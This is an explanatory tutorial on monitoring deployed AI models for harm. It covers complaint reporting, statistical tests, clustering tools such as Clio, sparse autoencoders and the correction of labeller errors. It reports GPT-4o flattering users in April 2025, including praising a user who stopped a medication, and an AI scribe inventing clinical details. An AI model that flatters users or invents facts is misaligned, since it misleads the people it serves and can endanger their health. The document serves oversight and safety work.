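# Generating and testing competing hypotheses about harms from deployed AI models

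## What a monitoring team receives and what it wants to know

Post-deployment monitoring of an AI model means finding out what harm the model does once the public is using it. Developers test models before release, but *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) argues that many risks depend on the context of use and may appear only once the models are deployed. A monitoring team therefore works largely from complaints. It gathers messages from users, conversations flagged by automatic filters, and accounts from journalists or researchers. It uses methods for sorting text to guess what harms could be behind them, then uses statistics to check those guesses against whatever arrives next. Many of the statistical methods come from the monitoring of vaccines and medicines, where reporting systems are long established. A *report* is one person's account of a problem with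 a specific AI system, whether sent to the monitoring team or posted in public.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them almost regardless of what they wrote. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken's article for the BBC, collects some of their posts. One Reddit user mentioned giving up a medication, and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Another user claimed that ChatGPT had praised a decision to save a toaster at the expense of several animals. It also praised someone for being angry at a person who asked for directions.

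By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly conceded that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Live Science reported in *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Late that night, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first announcement of the rollback, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

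The update had scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test (a trial in which some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one) seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, which was what had changed, and the company released the update based on the test scores and A/B results.

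The complaints exposed the problem even though no formal system collected them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that likes and retweets on Twitter (now X) served as a makeshift way to aggregate posts. Posts about sycophancy briefly dominated people's timelines, which showed that the problem affected a wide range of users and that they broadly agreed it was a problem. This took a good deal of luck, since the flattery reached nearly everyone and made for funny screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises, "spiritual delusions" that seemed to grow out of long exchanges with ChatGPT, but no quick fix followed. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because the delusions were harder to fix than the flattery. They also suspect that Reddit threads and magazine features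 make a weaker case against a system because they present one person's story at a time.

A slow change is even easier to miss. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum and found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy began to increase almost immediately after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. They then applied a *sequential test*, which stays valid however often one looks at the data, to the posts in date order. It would have raised an alert as early as 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged anything of the kind. But they chose the therapy theme in hindsight, and a team in 2024 might not have thought to look for it, even though the information was in the posts.

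### The parts of a reporting mechanism

*Aggregated Individual Reporting* describes a framework meant to provide the benefit of those April complaints without needing them to go viral. The *evaluated system* is one identifiable product, such as ChatGPT or a tool that writes up doctors' appointments. The *affected population* is everybody who may report on that product, which can include people who never used it, such as patients or the relatives of users. The *administrator*, who collects the reports, can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or a charity. A developer knows when each update went out and can reverse it, but can also decide to ignore an awkward finding. An outsider knows little beyond what people write in their reports and has to rely on the press or the courts.

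People in the affected population report particular experiences, and the administrator aggregates the reports over time into a picture of how the system behaves, then acts on certain findings. In VAERS, the United States' reporting system for vaccines, an adverse event that appears more often than its baseline frequency leads to a closer investigation of that vaccine and that side effect. Dai and colleagues imagine OpenAI monitoring ChatGPT for dangerous behaviour on a wide scale and responding by returning to the previous model. As of June 2026, they knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

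Collecting complaints is not enough to create such a mechanism. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond to the customer. Academics who analysed the complaints as a whole found troubling patterns, but as far as Dai and colleagues know, the database has not led to any enforcement or legislation.

The best-known public collections of AI failures are catalogues of incidents, which their editors compile mainly from news coverage. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents in that database, based on over 3,000 published reports. The database defines an incident as any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system had a part. By September 2026, the numbering on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*,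 had reached at least 1697, an entry about a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. That is a serious abuse, but it is mostly evidence about the officer. Even a thousand such entries, each about a different system, would not show how often any one of those systems goes wrong. The OECD runs a similar monitor of AI incidents, which it offers to policymakers as an evidence base.

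The editors acknowledge that when a popular chatbot fails thousands of people in nearly the same way, it is unclear whether to count one incident or thousands. They also note that some harms are hard to record as incidents because they are spread so thinly that no individual case looks like harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) adds that independent databases often lack the information engineers would need to learn from a failure. It also distinguishes between a *hazard* (a condition of the system that could lead to harm), a *near miss* and a *harm event*, which is useful when reading complaints. For example, a user who spots a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer and doesn't follow it has had a near miss, and may well report it.

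### What makes a harm hypothesis testable

A *harm hypothesis* is a checkable claim that specifies the harm, the people or circumstances, a level to compare with, and a period. No set of reports could disprove "The assistant gives bad medical advice", even if it fairly summarizes a worrying week. "Since the March update, adults who ask about prescription drugs have received harmful advice more often than before" comes much closer to being checkable.

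The comparison level is what gives a count its meaning, since any product with millions of users draws some complaints of every kind. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, write it into the test itself. Take a group of people $G$. Let $\mu_G^0$ be its share of everyone who could have reported, and $\mu_G$ its share of the reports that actually come in. They test

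$$\mu_G \le \beta\,\mu_G^0 \quad\text{against}\quad \mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0,$$

where $\beta$ is the factor by which the group may exceed its expected share before anyone should care. This requires many reports about one system and a known population to set them against, and they explicitly exclude accident catalogues from the method. A theme can take the place of the group. The comparison is then with the theme's own past frequency, as in the r/ChatGPT study. Either way the team is counting reports, and getting from a share of reports to a rate of harm takes further assumptions about who complains and why.

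Misidentifying who is affected can hide or blur an effect. When doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, it seemed to them common among recipients in general. Later analysis of VAERS reports found the elevated risk in younger men. Choosing the wrong period can also hide an effect. If a harm began with last week's update, a count over the whole year will hide it.

A team also needs to keep several hypotheses open at once, because a rise in complaints can have different causes. A *rival explanation* is another account of the same pattern, such as a newspaper story that sent more people to the complaint form, a new kind of user, or a change in how reports are sorted. Chance is always a possible explanation. *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence*, in the Czech daily Hospodářské noviny, reports that under OpenAI's 2026 scheme for disclosing incidents, the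 company publishes cases before it understands them and warns that some may turn out to be accidents that are not part of a wider trend.

The April episode shows the risk of considering only one hypothesis. The hypothesis that the new update flattered users was true, and the rollback dealt with it. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the restored version, from late March, was also among those Altman had called sycophantic, and that company leaders had been getting puzzling emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A team that considered only the April hypothesis would have ended its investigation on 29 April with that problem still in the product.

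### The medication example

An invented case makes the statistics easier to follow. An assistant receives 200 reports a week. A *labeller*, which may be a person, a classifier or a language model, decides which of them concern harmful medication advice. Normally these make up 2% of the total, about four a week, and this is the *reference share*: the share that the theme has when nothing unusual is happening. The team does not want to chase every small fluctuation, so it asks for a signal only if the share exceeds 3%, or six a week on average. In the notation above, $\beta$ is 1.5. Then the developer ships an update and the true share rises to 5%, about ten a week. The team does not know this. It sees only the weekly counts, which scatter around ten. Finally, the team accepts a 5% probability of raising a signal when it should not. (That 5% has nothing to do with the 5% share.)

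The *null hypothesis* is the claim that a test may reject. Here it is that nothing unusual is happening, meaning that the share of medication complaints is 3% or less. A *signal* means that the evidence against the null hypothesis has crossed a threshold fixed beforehand. It calls for an investigation but does not prove harm, because a newspaper story could also have raised the number of complaints.

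The team can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a signal when the share is no higher than 3%, and a *missed harm* is the absence of a signal when the share is higher. The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a signal when there is a real increase. Power depends on the size of the increase, so a rise to 20% would be hard to miss, while a rise to 3.1% would be nearly impossible to detect.

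The *p-value* measures how surprising the data would be if the null were true. Suppose the team decided in advance to judge by one particular week, and ten medication complaints arrive that week. If the true share were exactly 3% and people reported independently, ten or more would arrive in about 8% of weeks. The p-value is therefore 0.08, which is above the 5% allowance, so there is no signal. Eleven complaints would give a p-value of 0.04, which would be a signal. Because the calculation assumes the null is true, it can't show how likely the null is, so a p-value of 0.04 doesn't mean there is a 4% probability that the assistant is harmless.

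If the theme's true share is 5%, it averages ten complaints a week, and the test has a power of about 42%, the chance that a single week reaches the threshold of eleven. In the other 58% of weeks, the team misses a harm that has more than doubled the complaints. Waiting for more weeks of data would help, but applying the same rule afresh every Monday would not be safe, because each look is another opportunity for a false alarm. Evidence measures called e-values exist largely to make repeated looks valid.

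### An open list, and what it costs to extend it

In practice nobody has a full list of harms in advance, though everything so far has assumed that somebody already thought of medication advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the New York Times that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The newspaper went on to find nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. This kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI staff had argued about emotionally vulnerable users as far back as 2020, when the companion app Replika was building on the company's models, but nobody was counting such cases.

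Even a theme already on the list may be outdated. In the r/ChatGPT study, the first set of themes that Dai and colleagues drew up, from the forum's first 16 weeks, included one about using ChatGPT as a therapist. Tests based on that early version raised no alert at any of the start dates they tried, probably because it captured later posts about therapy too poorly. The October 2024 alert required a set of themes from April 2024. So the *hypothesis set*, which is everything under test plus everything already decided or dropped, has to change during monitoring.

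Watching more themes means more false alarms or slower detection. If a team watches twenty themes in which nothing is wrong, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one false alarm on average. It can limit the overall risk by dividing a single 5% among the tests, but each test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so a real harm continues for longer. On the Reddit data the delay was modest, typically a few weeks where the theme was well defined. In the medication example, three extra weeks would mean about thirty more complaints, plus the people who took the advice and never complained.

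## Drawing candidate hypotheses from reports and conversations

A team first draws *candidates*, which are untested hypotheses about harm, from reports and conversations. Missing a candidate is worse than including a bad one, because no later test will look for the missed harm, while a bad candidate does limited damage if the team checks it on reports that played no part in suggesting it.

### Listing every combination of known features

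If a complaint form asks for age, language and product version, a program can list every group those answers define. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting*, Dai and colleagues imagine a charity that collects complaints about a bank's loan algorithm and finds that the bank rejects financially healthy Black applicants at a higher rate. A team that looked at race and financial health separately might miss the disparity.

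The list grows quickly. Suppose there are $d$ features and feature $j$ has $m_j$ possible values. A group either fixes one of those values or leaves the feature open, which makes $m_j+1$ choices per feature. Leaving out the group that contains everybody, the number of groups is

$$N=\prod_{j=1}^{d}(m_j+1)-1.$$

In the medication example, suppose the form records five age bands, two sexes, four languages, three devices, three product versions and ten classes of drug. Combining one or more of these features gives 15,839 possible groups, compared with 200 reports a week. Ten yes-or-no features would give 59,048 groups, and twenty would give about 3.5 billion. Allowing at most two features per group reduces the 15,839 to 310, but excludes groups defined by three features, such as older Spanish speakers who ask about blood thinners.

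The list is exact and is the same on every run. It covers only what the form records, and a form designed before April 2025 probably would not have had a field for flattery.

### Clustering conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to find uses of its assistant, Claude, that nobody had thought to look for. A language model first reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm groups these embeddings into clusters. It places $k$ centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.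 A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Finally, Clio sorts the thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings, and analysts browse the result as a map. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 artificial chats from a known list of topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is reassuring about Clio's ability to sort chats by topic, but every artificial chat was written from a listed topic, and real harms don't fit categories as neatly.

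In real traffic, Clio found a large group of accounts all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they were a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic also ran Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections, and after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer that October.

What Clio finds depends on the question it clusters by. If it clusters by what the user wanted, a dangerous answer about blood thinners will be grouped with thousands of good answers about medicines under a harmless title. The team needs a second measurement to find it. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score each conversation for how concerning it looked, then compared each cluster's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures mostly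 agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A team that starts from flagged conversations can't draw candidate hypotheses from the ones the filter misses.

Clio can also miss rare harms. Tamkin and colleagues say it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, ordinary runs also discard clusters with few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cut-off. Anthropic turns this filter off in safety investigations and restricts who may see the results. An outside group with only the published summaries would not learn of a harm that affected 30 people.

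### What doctors reported about AI scribes

The same technique works on complaints, which are shorter than conversations and already about something that went wrong. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied one such product, Abridge, in a large US hospital system. Doctors could comment in the app on the note for any appointment. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used Abridge for 50,123 appointments, and 55 of them left a total of 467 comments.

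Dai and colleagues embedded the comments and clustered them with BERTopic, a standard tool that sets aside texts that fit no cluster as noise. The first pass set aside 148 comments, some of which clearly described safety problems. Some clusters held praise or fragments such as "Hi". So they removed 77 comments that had nothing to do with safety and clustered the other 390 again, which separated the kinds of error more clearly. They labelled the clusters both by hand and with GPT-4o. GPT-4o summarized the filtered comments well, but its summary of the full unfiltered set was less orderly.

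Medication errors were the largest cluster, with 72 comments, or 18.5% of those about safety. The scribe had misspelled drug names, recorded wrong doses, left out instructions for tapering off a drug, and made up some details. Doctors also complained that it omitted discussions of surgical risks, mixed up who had said what, and recorded conditions the patient did not have.

The second-largest cluster, with 67 comments, was about missing details in sleep medicine and seems to have come mostly from one prolific sleep specialist. When Dai and colleagues kept at most ten comments per doctor, choosing those closest to the doctor's average comment, the sleep cluster shrank but still had 13 comments. A cluster's size can therefore depend as much on how many comments one person writes as on how often the product fails.

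None of this gives the absolute risk, because the 18.5% is a share of complaints. Dividing 72 comments by 50,123 appointments gives 0.14%, but that isn't an error rate either, because 415 of the 470 doctors never commented and a doctor may correct a note without reporting it. In a separate survey, with 428 responses from 279 doctors who mostly used other companies' scribes, doctors also reported invented diagnoses and praised accurate notes that needed little editing. Dai and colleagues treat their results as signs that safety problems exist. That is enough to propose a candidate hypothesis, "the scribe records medication doses wrongly", but the team would still need a reference share to test it.

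### Sparse autoencoders

K-means puts each text in exactly one cluster, but a text can be about several things. If a daughter reports that the assistant flattered her elderly father into stopping his blood thinners, her complaint is about flattery, old age and medicines. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, can record all three because it rewrites an embedding as a short list of active features.

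Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a method on this idea and called it HypotheSAEs. It takes a collection of texts and a *target*, some outcome $y_i$ recorded for each text. For a monitoring team, the target could be whether a report came in after the March update. Text $i$ has an embedding $e_i$, in their case 1,536 numbers long. The autoencoder computes

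$$z_i=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(\operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e_i-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat e_i=W_{\text{dec}}\,z_i+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces one activation for each of $M$ features. *Top-K* keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative ones to zero. The second equation rebuilds the embedding from what is left. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to reduce the rebuilding error $\lVert e_i-\hat e_i\rVert_2^2$, with an extra term that stops features from falling out of use. Since the network can use only $k$ features to rebuild each text's embedding, the error is smaller when each feature stands for something that recurs across many texts, and these features often match concepts that people recognize. $M$ sets the number of concepts for the whole collection, about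 a thousand in these experiments.

To pick features, the method predicts the target from the activations with a *lasso*, a regression that charges a penalty for every coefficient that isn't zero:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac1N\lVert y-Z\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1 .$$

Here $Z$ holds the activations of all $N$ texts. Raising $\lambda$ pushes more coefficients to zero, and the method tunes $\lambda$ until the number of features with nonzero coefficients equals the number of hypotheses the user wants.

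At this point a feature is only a column of numbers. A language model reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and writes a phrase that distinguishes them. It does this three times, and a second model applies each phrase to 200 further texts. The method keeps the phrase that agrees best with the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a different check, in which the model predicts from the phrase alone which words of a new text will activate the feature.

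Movva and colleagues prove that a good phrase inherits the predictive value of its feature. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average target between texts where the feature is active and texts where it isn't, ignoring the sign, and let $S(\hat Z)$ be the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the phrase. *Recall* is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the phrase. *Precision* is the share of texts fitting the phrase that activate the feature. For a target between 0 and 1,

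$$S(\hat Z)\ \ge\ S(Z)-\frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z=0],\Pr[Z=0]\}} .$$

Suppose reports that activate a feature are 30 percentage points more likely to date from after the update, and that the feature and the phrase each apply to 5% of reports. If the phrase's recall and precision are both 0.9, it still separates the reports by at least 19 points. If they are both 0.7, the lower bound falls below zero, so the phrase may not separate the reports at all, even though the feature does.

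The lasso is fitted to the whole collection, so it can miss a harm to a small group. If the update also attracted many programmers, the strongest features after March will be about code. To correct for this, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, subtract from every activation, and from the target, the average within the text's own subgroup, so that only differences inside subgroups remain. They then give rare subgroups more weight. They tested this on summaries of US bills in which they had planted known differences, and scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. When the relevant topics were rare, the plain lasso scored 0.23, the same as a random baseline, and the corrected version scored 0.53.

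The team has to name the subgroup in advance but doesn't have to specify how it differs. The repair also fails when a difference goes in opposite directions in two subgroups. For that case, Xu and colleagues let each feature's coefficient vary by subgroup, which means estimating many more coefficients.

A series of negative results has made some researchers sceptical of sparse autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues respond in *Position* that the tool may be worse for acting on known concepts but still very good at finding unknown ones. On that view, a team would use it to identify a concept such as "harmful medication advice" and then count cases with an ordinary classifier.

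### Asking a language model how two sets of texts differ

A simpler approach is to show a language model some reports from before the update and some from after, and ask what changed. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to do this and used a second model to rank its descriptions by how well they held on a larger sample. On 54 tasks with human-written descriptions, a small GPT-3 model produced a similar description 7% of the time. Fine-tuning and ranking raised this to 61%, and the largest GPT-3 reached 76%.

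In a follow-up, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, also told the model what the user wanted to learn, for example how the side effects of two drugs differ. Their system puts half of each collection aside. It prompts the model again and again with different random samples from the other half until it has 60 hypotheses. A smaller model then judges how surely each hypothesis $h$ holds for each text $x$, which gives a number $T'(h,x)$ between 0 and 1, and the system computes

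$$V'(h)=\mathbb E_{x\sim A}[T'(h,x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim B}[T'(h,x)],$$

the difference between collections $A$ and $B$. It drops hypotheses whose difference could easily be chance.

They tested this on 300 artificial problems, each with a planted difference and a more obvious distraction. For example, the two collections might differ somewhat in topic, which was the difference to find, while one was entirely in English and the other in French. GPT-4 found the planted difference 27% of the time with both the goal and the check, 15% without the goal, and 8% without the check. Newer models presumably do better, but their proposals still need checking for the same reason.

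The checking model also overstated differences between groups. Reviewers of a low-cost airline mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviewers of its parent company, by 38 percentage points according to the model but 16 according to human raters. The model's figure was higher than the human raters' in all five examples that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail. Part of the gap may arise because the model's figures came from the same half of the data that was used to generate the hypotheses.

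Prompting also works poorly for rare complaints. If harmful medication advice makes up 5% of reports, a prompt with 20 random reports contains no such complaints 36% of the time and at least two only 26% of the time. A model is unlikely to detect a pattern from one complaint. In the bill-summary experiment, direct prompting scored up to 0.41 when the relevant topics were common, slightly better than the plain lasso, but at most 0.09 when they were rare.

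Reading every text separately avoids the sampling problem. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, gave models 297 faulty outputs from other language systems and asked them to name the most important problem in each. The best models named the same problem as a human annotator about two thirds of the time. They tended to give superficial explanations. For example, when a question was ambiguous and the supposedly wrong answer was fine, GPT-4o noted only that an expected term was missing.

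### Harms that users and experts propose

People can propose harms directly, and they often know what the model should have answered. In 2021, Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for a process in which one user posts an odd result on social media, others try it for themselves, and together they work out the problem. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting*, Dai and colleagues see the same pattern in the April 2025 complaints about ChatGPT. Some users noticed that it had become worse at quantitative tasks they knew well. Others tested it deliberately, for instance by giving it monologues by unsavoury fictional characters to see whether it would approve.

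In *user-driven auditing*, researchers organize the search by asking users to look for problems and explain what they found. This has uncovered problems nobody had listed and shown that users disagree about what counts as a problem. According to Dai and colleagues, though, most of this work consists of small case studies, and researchers have found it hard to combine the feedback and get anyone to act on it.

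Experts are needed where a lay reader can't recognize the harm. A doctor, for example, would immediately see that a tapering schedule is missing. Zhong and colleagues, who relied on paid online workers to judge their hypotheses, concede that medical training is needed to decide whether someone's account of taking drugs involves psychedelics. A practical routine is for the expert to read a sample of reports and write down, for each problem, what the system did, what it should have done and whom the mistake could hurt. These notes already contain most of a harm hypothesis, but writing them is slow, and two experts will not produce the same list.

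The reporting form influences what people propose. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or vague reporting rules either discourage people from reporting or bring in large numbers of poor reports. They recommend requiring companies to report a few narrowly defined, severe events and leaving the rest voluntary. The voluntary reports are more useful for finding new harms, since the mandatory ones only cover harms that somebody has already defined.

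### How the methods compare

Movva and colleagues ran four methods on the same three collections: news headlines with their click rates, restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per collection. A hypothesis passed if it predicted the outcome in texts the method had not used, after controlling for the other 19. They also measured how well each method recovered five known topics from Wikipedia articles.

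| Method | How it finds candidates | Survived, out of 60 | Recovery of known topics (F1) | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | sparse autoencoder, then labels | 45 | 0.58 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | clusters, then labels | 23 | 0.48 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | network trained on the outcome, then labels | 24 | 0.15 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | language model proposes from examples | 20 | 0.15 | $11.02 |

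This comparison comes from the paper that introduced HypotheSAEs, and the models date from 2024, so the gaps may not hold today. A hypothesis that survives is also only predictive, and may be of no interest. One survivor was that Republican speeches contain the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", presumably because Republicans held the majority at the time and ran the proceedings. A monitoring team will find many true but uninteresting candidates like this one.

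How specific the candidates are matters as much as how many survive. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which more or less restates a low rating. HypotheSAEs found that bad reviews mention food poisoning. This explained only 2% of the variation in ratings on its own, because so few reviews mention it, but a health inspector would want to know it. HypotheSAEs also makes mistakes about specificity. It narrowed a topic about roads in the north-eastern United States to New York state routes, and widened one about battles since 1800 to historical battles.

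The published survival rate for hypotheses that language models propose and check is hard to interpret because it comes from a selected sample. Zhong and colleagues' 2023 system produced 3,296 findings on real data. They picked 21 that looked relevant and likely to pass, paid about $1,500 for human raters, and kept 13. Nobody knows how many of the other 3,275 would have passed.

Stability across reruns has received less attention. Only the list of feature combinations is certain to be the same each time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Grouping by language model can be fragile too. When Chirkova and colleagues had GPT-4o sort artificial complaints in a single prompt, its agreement with the true grouping fell from perfect at 100 items to almost none at 1,000. A team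 can measure stability by running the procedure five times with different random seeds and counting how many runs produce each candidate. It should keep candidates that appear only once, because a rare harm is likely to be among them.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes having machines generate a very large number of hypotheses and pair them with an equally large number of tests. The team then does not have to choose among hypotheses early, but it has to run more tests.

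### Removing duplicates and building a tree

All the automatic methods produce duplicate hypotheses. Zhong and colleagues' system returned "mentions the staff being rude and unhelpful" next to a close paraphrase, and several Clio clusters may describe the same behaviour. Comparing the wording catches only obvious duplicates. Having the labeller apply every candidate to the same batch of reports, then comparing which reports each candidate matches, is more reliable.

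In the medication example, there were 1,600 reports in the eight weeks after the update. Suppose "harmful medication advice" matches 80 of them and "dangerous advice about prescription drugs" matches 78, with 74 in common. Together they cover 84 reports, so the overlap is 74/84, or 88%, and the team can merge the two candidates. "Wrong doses" matches 30 reports, 28 of which are among the 80. Its overlap with "harmful medication advice" is only 28/82, or 34%, but 93% of its reports also match that broader candidate. The team should therefore file it under "harmful medication advice" as a special case instead of merging the two.

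Chirkova and colleagues offer a rule for sorting new complaints as they arrive. A language model compares each new problem with the current list of types and either adds one to the count for an existing type or creates a new type with a name and a short description. When GPT-4o followed this rule, its groupings scored 0.73 on artificial data with a known answer and 0.14 on real errors that people had sorted by hand, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of that gap is legitimate disagreement about how finely to divide the errors, which is a reason to keep several levels of detail.

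Broad and narrow hypotheses are both useful because each can reveal an increase that the other barely shows. Suppose complaints about wrong doses for children normally come once a fortnight and rise to three a week, while nothing else changes. The narrow count has grown sixfold, but all medication complaints together have risen only from four a week to six and a half, barely above the six that the team tolerates. If the same increase were spread over twenty kinds of medication error, each narrow count would stay tiny and only the broad count would rise noticeably. So the team keeps both hypotheses in a tree, with "harmful medication advice" as the parent and "wrong doses for children" below it. It also records that they share reports, because a rise in the narrow count automatically raises the broad one and isn't separate evidence.

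### Harms that never become reports

People can only report the harms they notice. A doctor who spots a wrong dose in the scribe's note corrects it and may send a comment. A doctor who misses it signs the note and reports nothing, so the feedback tends to leave out the errors most likely to reach a patient. A rejected loan applicant sees only their own rejection and can't know that the bank approved similar people. To find such harms, the team has to compare outputs with the truth or with each other, for example by checking a random sample of notes against recordings or by deliberately searching for failures.

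People also rarely complain about what they enjoy, and users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like GPT-4o's flattery. Reading conversations helps somewhat, because Clio processes a happy user's chat like any other. But as Tamkin and colleagues point out, Clio analyzes only the conversation, not what the person does afterwards. If someone stops taking a medicine after a warm and encouraging chat, the transcript looks like a success.

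Other harms fall on people who never use the system. In the AI-scribe study, every comment came from a doctor. Patients whose histories the scribe got wrong had no way to submit feedback, and many may never have read the note. A team can open its feedback form to patients and relatives, but that only helps if they know an AI system was involved. The spam operation that Clio uncovered used Claude to produce text to push pages up the search rankings. Its operators got what they wanted, and people who later landed on the pages had no reason to complain to Anthropic.

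## Making a hypothesis testable and telling it apart from rival explanations

A candidate such as "harmful medication advice" is still only a theme. To test it, a team needs a number it can compute the same way every week, and needs to know what besides a worse assistant could raise that number.

### From a theme to a weekly number

The team first writes down which reports count. In the medication example, a report might count if it describes an answer about taking, stopping, combining or dosing a medicine, and if following that answer would put a patient at risk. The team also decides how to handle borderline cases, for example by counting a report from a user who noticed a wrong dose and didn't follow it as a near miss, but excluding a complaint that the assistant refused to discuss painkillers. If two people apply the definition to the same fifty reports and often disagree, the wording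 needs more work. If the wording changes later, the team starts a new series of counts, because the old and new counts don't measure the same thing.

These choices matter more for rarer themes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported figures.

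Next, the labeller applies the definition, and it makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the share of reports on the theme that it catches. Its *specificity* $q_0$ is the share of all other reports that it correctly leaves out. If the true share of the theme is $\theta$, the labelled share is

$$p=\theta\,q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

So far the medication example has assumed a perfect labeller. Suppose instead that it has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. If the true share is 2%, the measured share will be $0.02\times0.95+0.98\times0.02$, or 3.86%. In a week with 200 reports, the labeller flags about eight, and only about half of those are really about harmful medication advice. The theme is so rare that even a 2% error rate on the other reports produces about as many false flags as correct ones.

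Now suppose the company supplying the labeller's language model updates it, and specificity falls by one percentage point, to 97%. The labelled share rises to 4.84%, although the assistant is giving no more harmful advice than before. This looks like a breach, because with the old labeller a true share of 3%, the most the team tolerates, would have produced a labelled share of 4.79%.

If the team knows the error rates, it can solve the equation for the true share. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978:

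$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With the original error rates, $(0.0386-0.02)/0.93$ gives back 2%. But if the team still assumes a specificity of 98% after it has slipped, the formula gives 3.05%, and the team would mistake the labeller's error for a finding.

To measure the error rates, somebody has to label a sample by hand. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether two reviewers' comments were similar. The model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its specificity was 96.8%. At that rate, it would label 3.2% of pairs as similar even if none were. When the model labels a smaller share than that as similar, the study sets the share corrected for labelling errors to zero.

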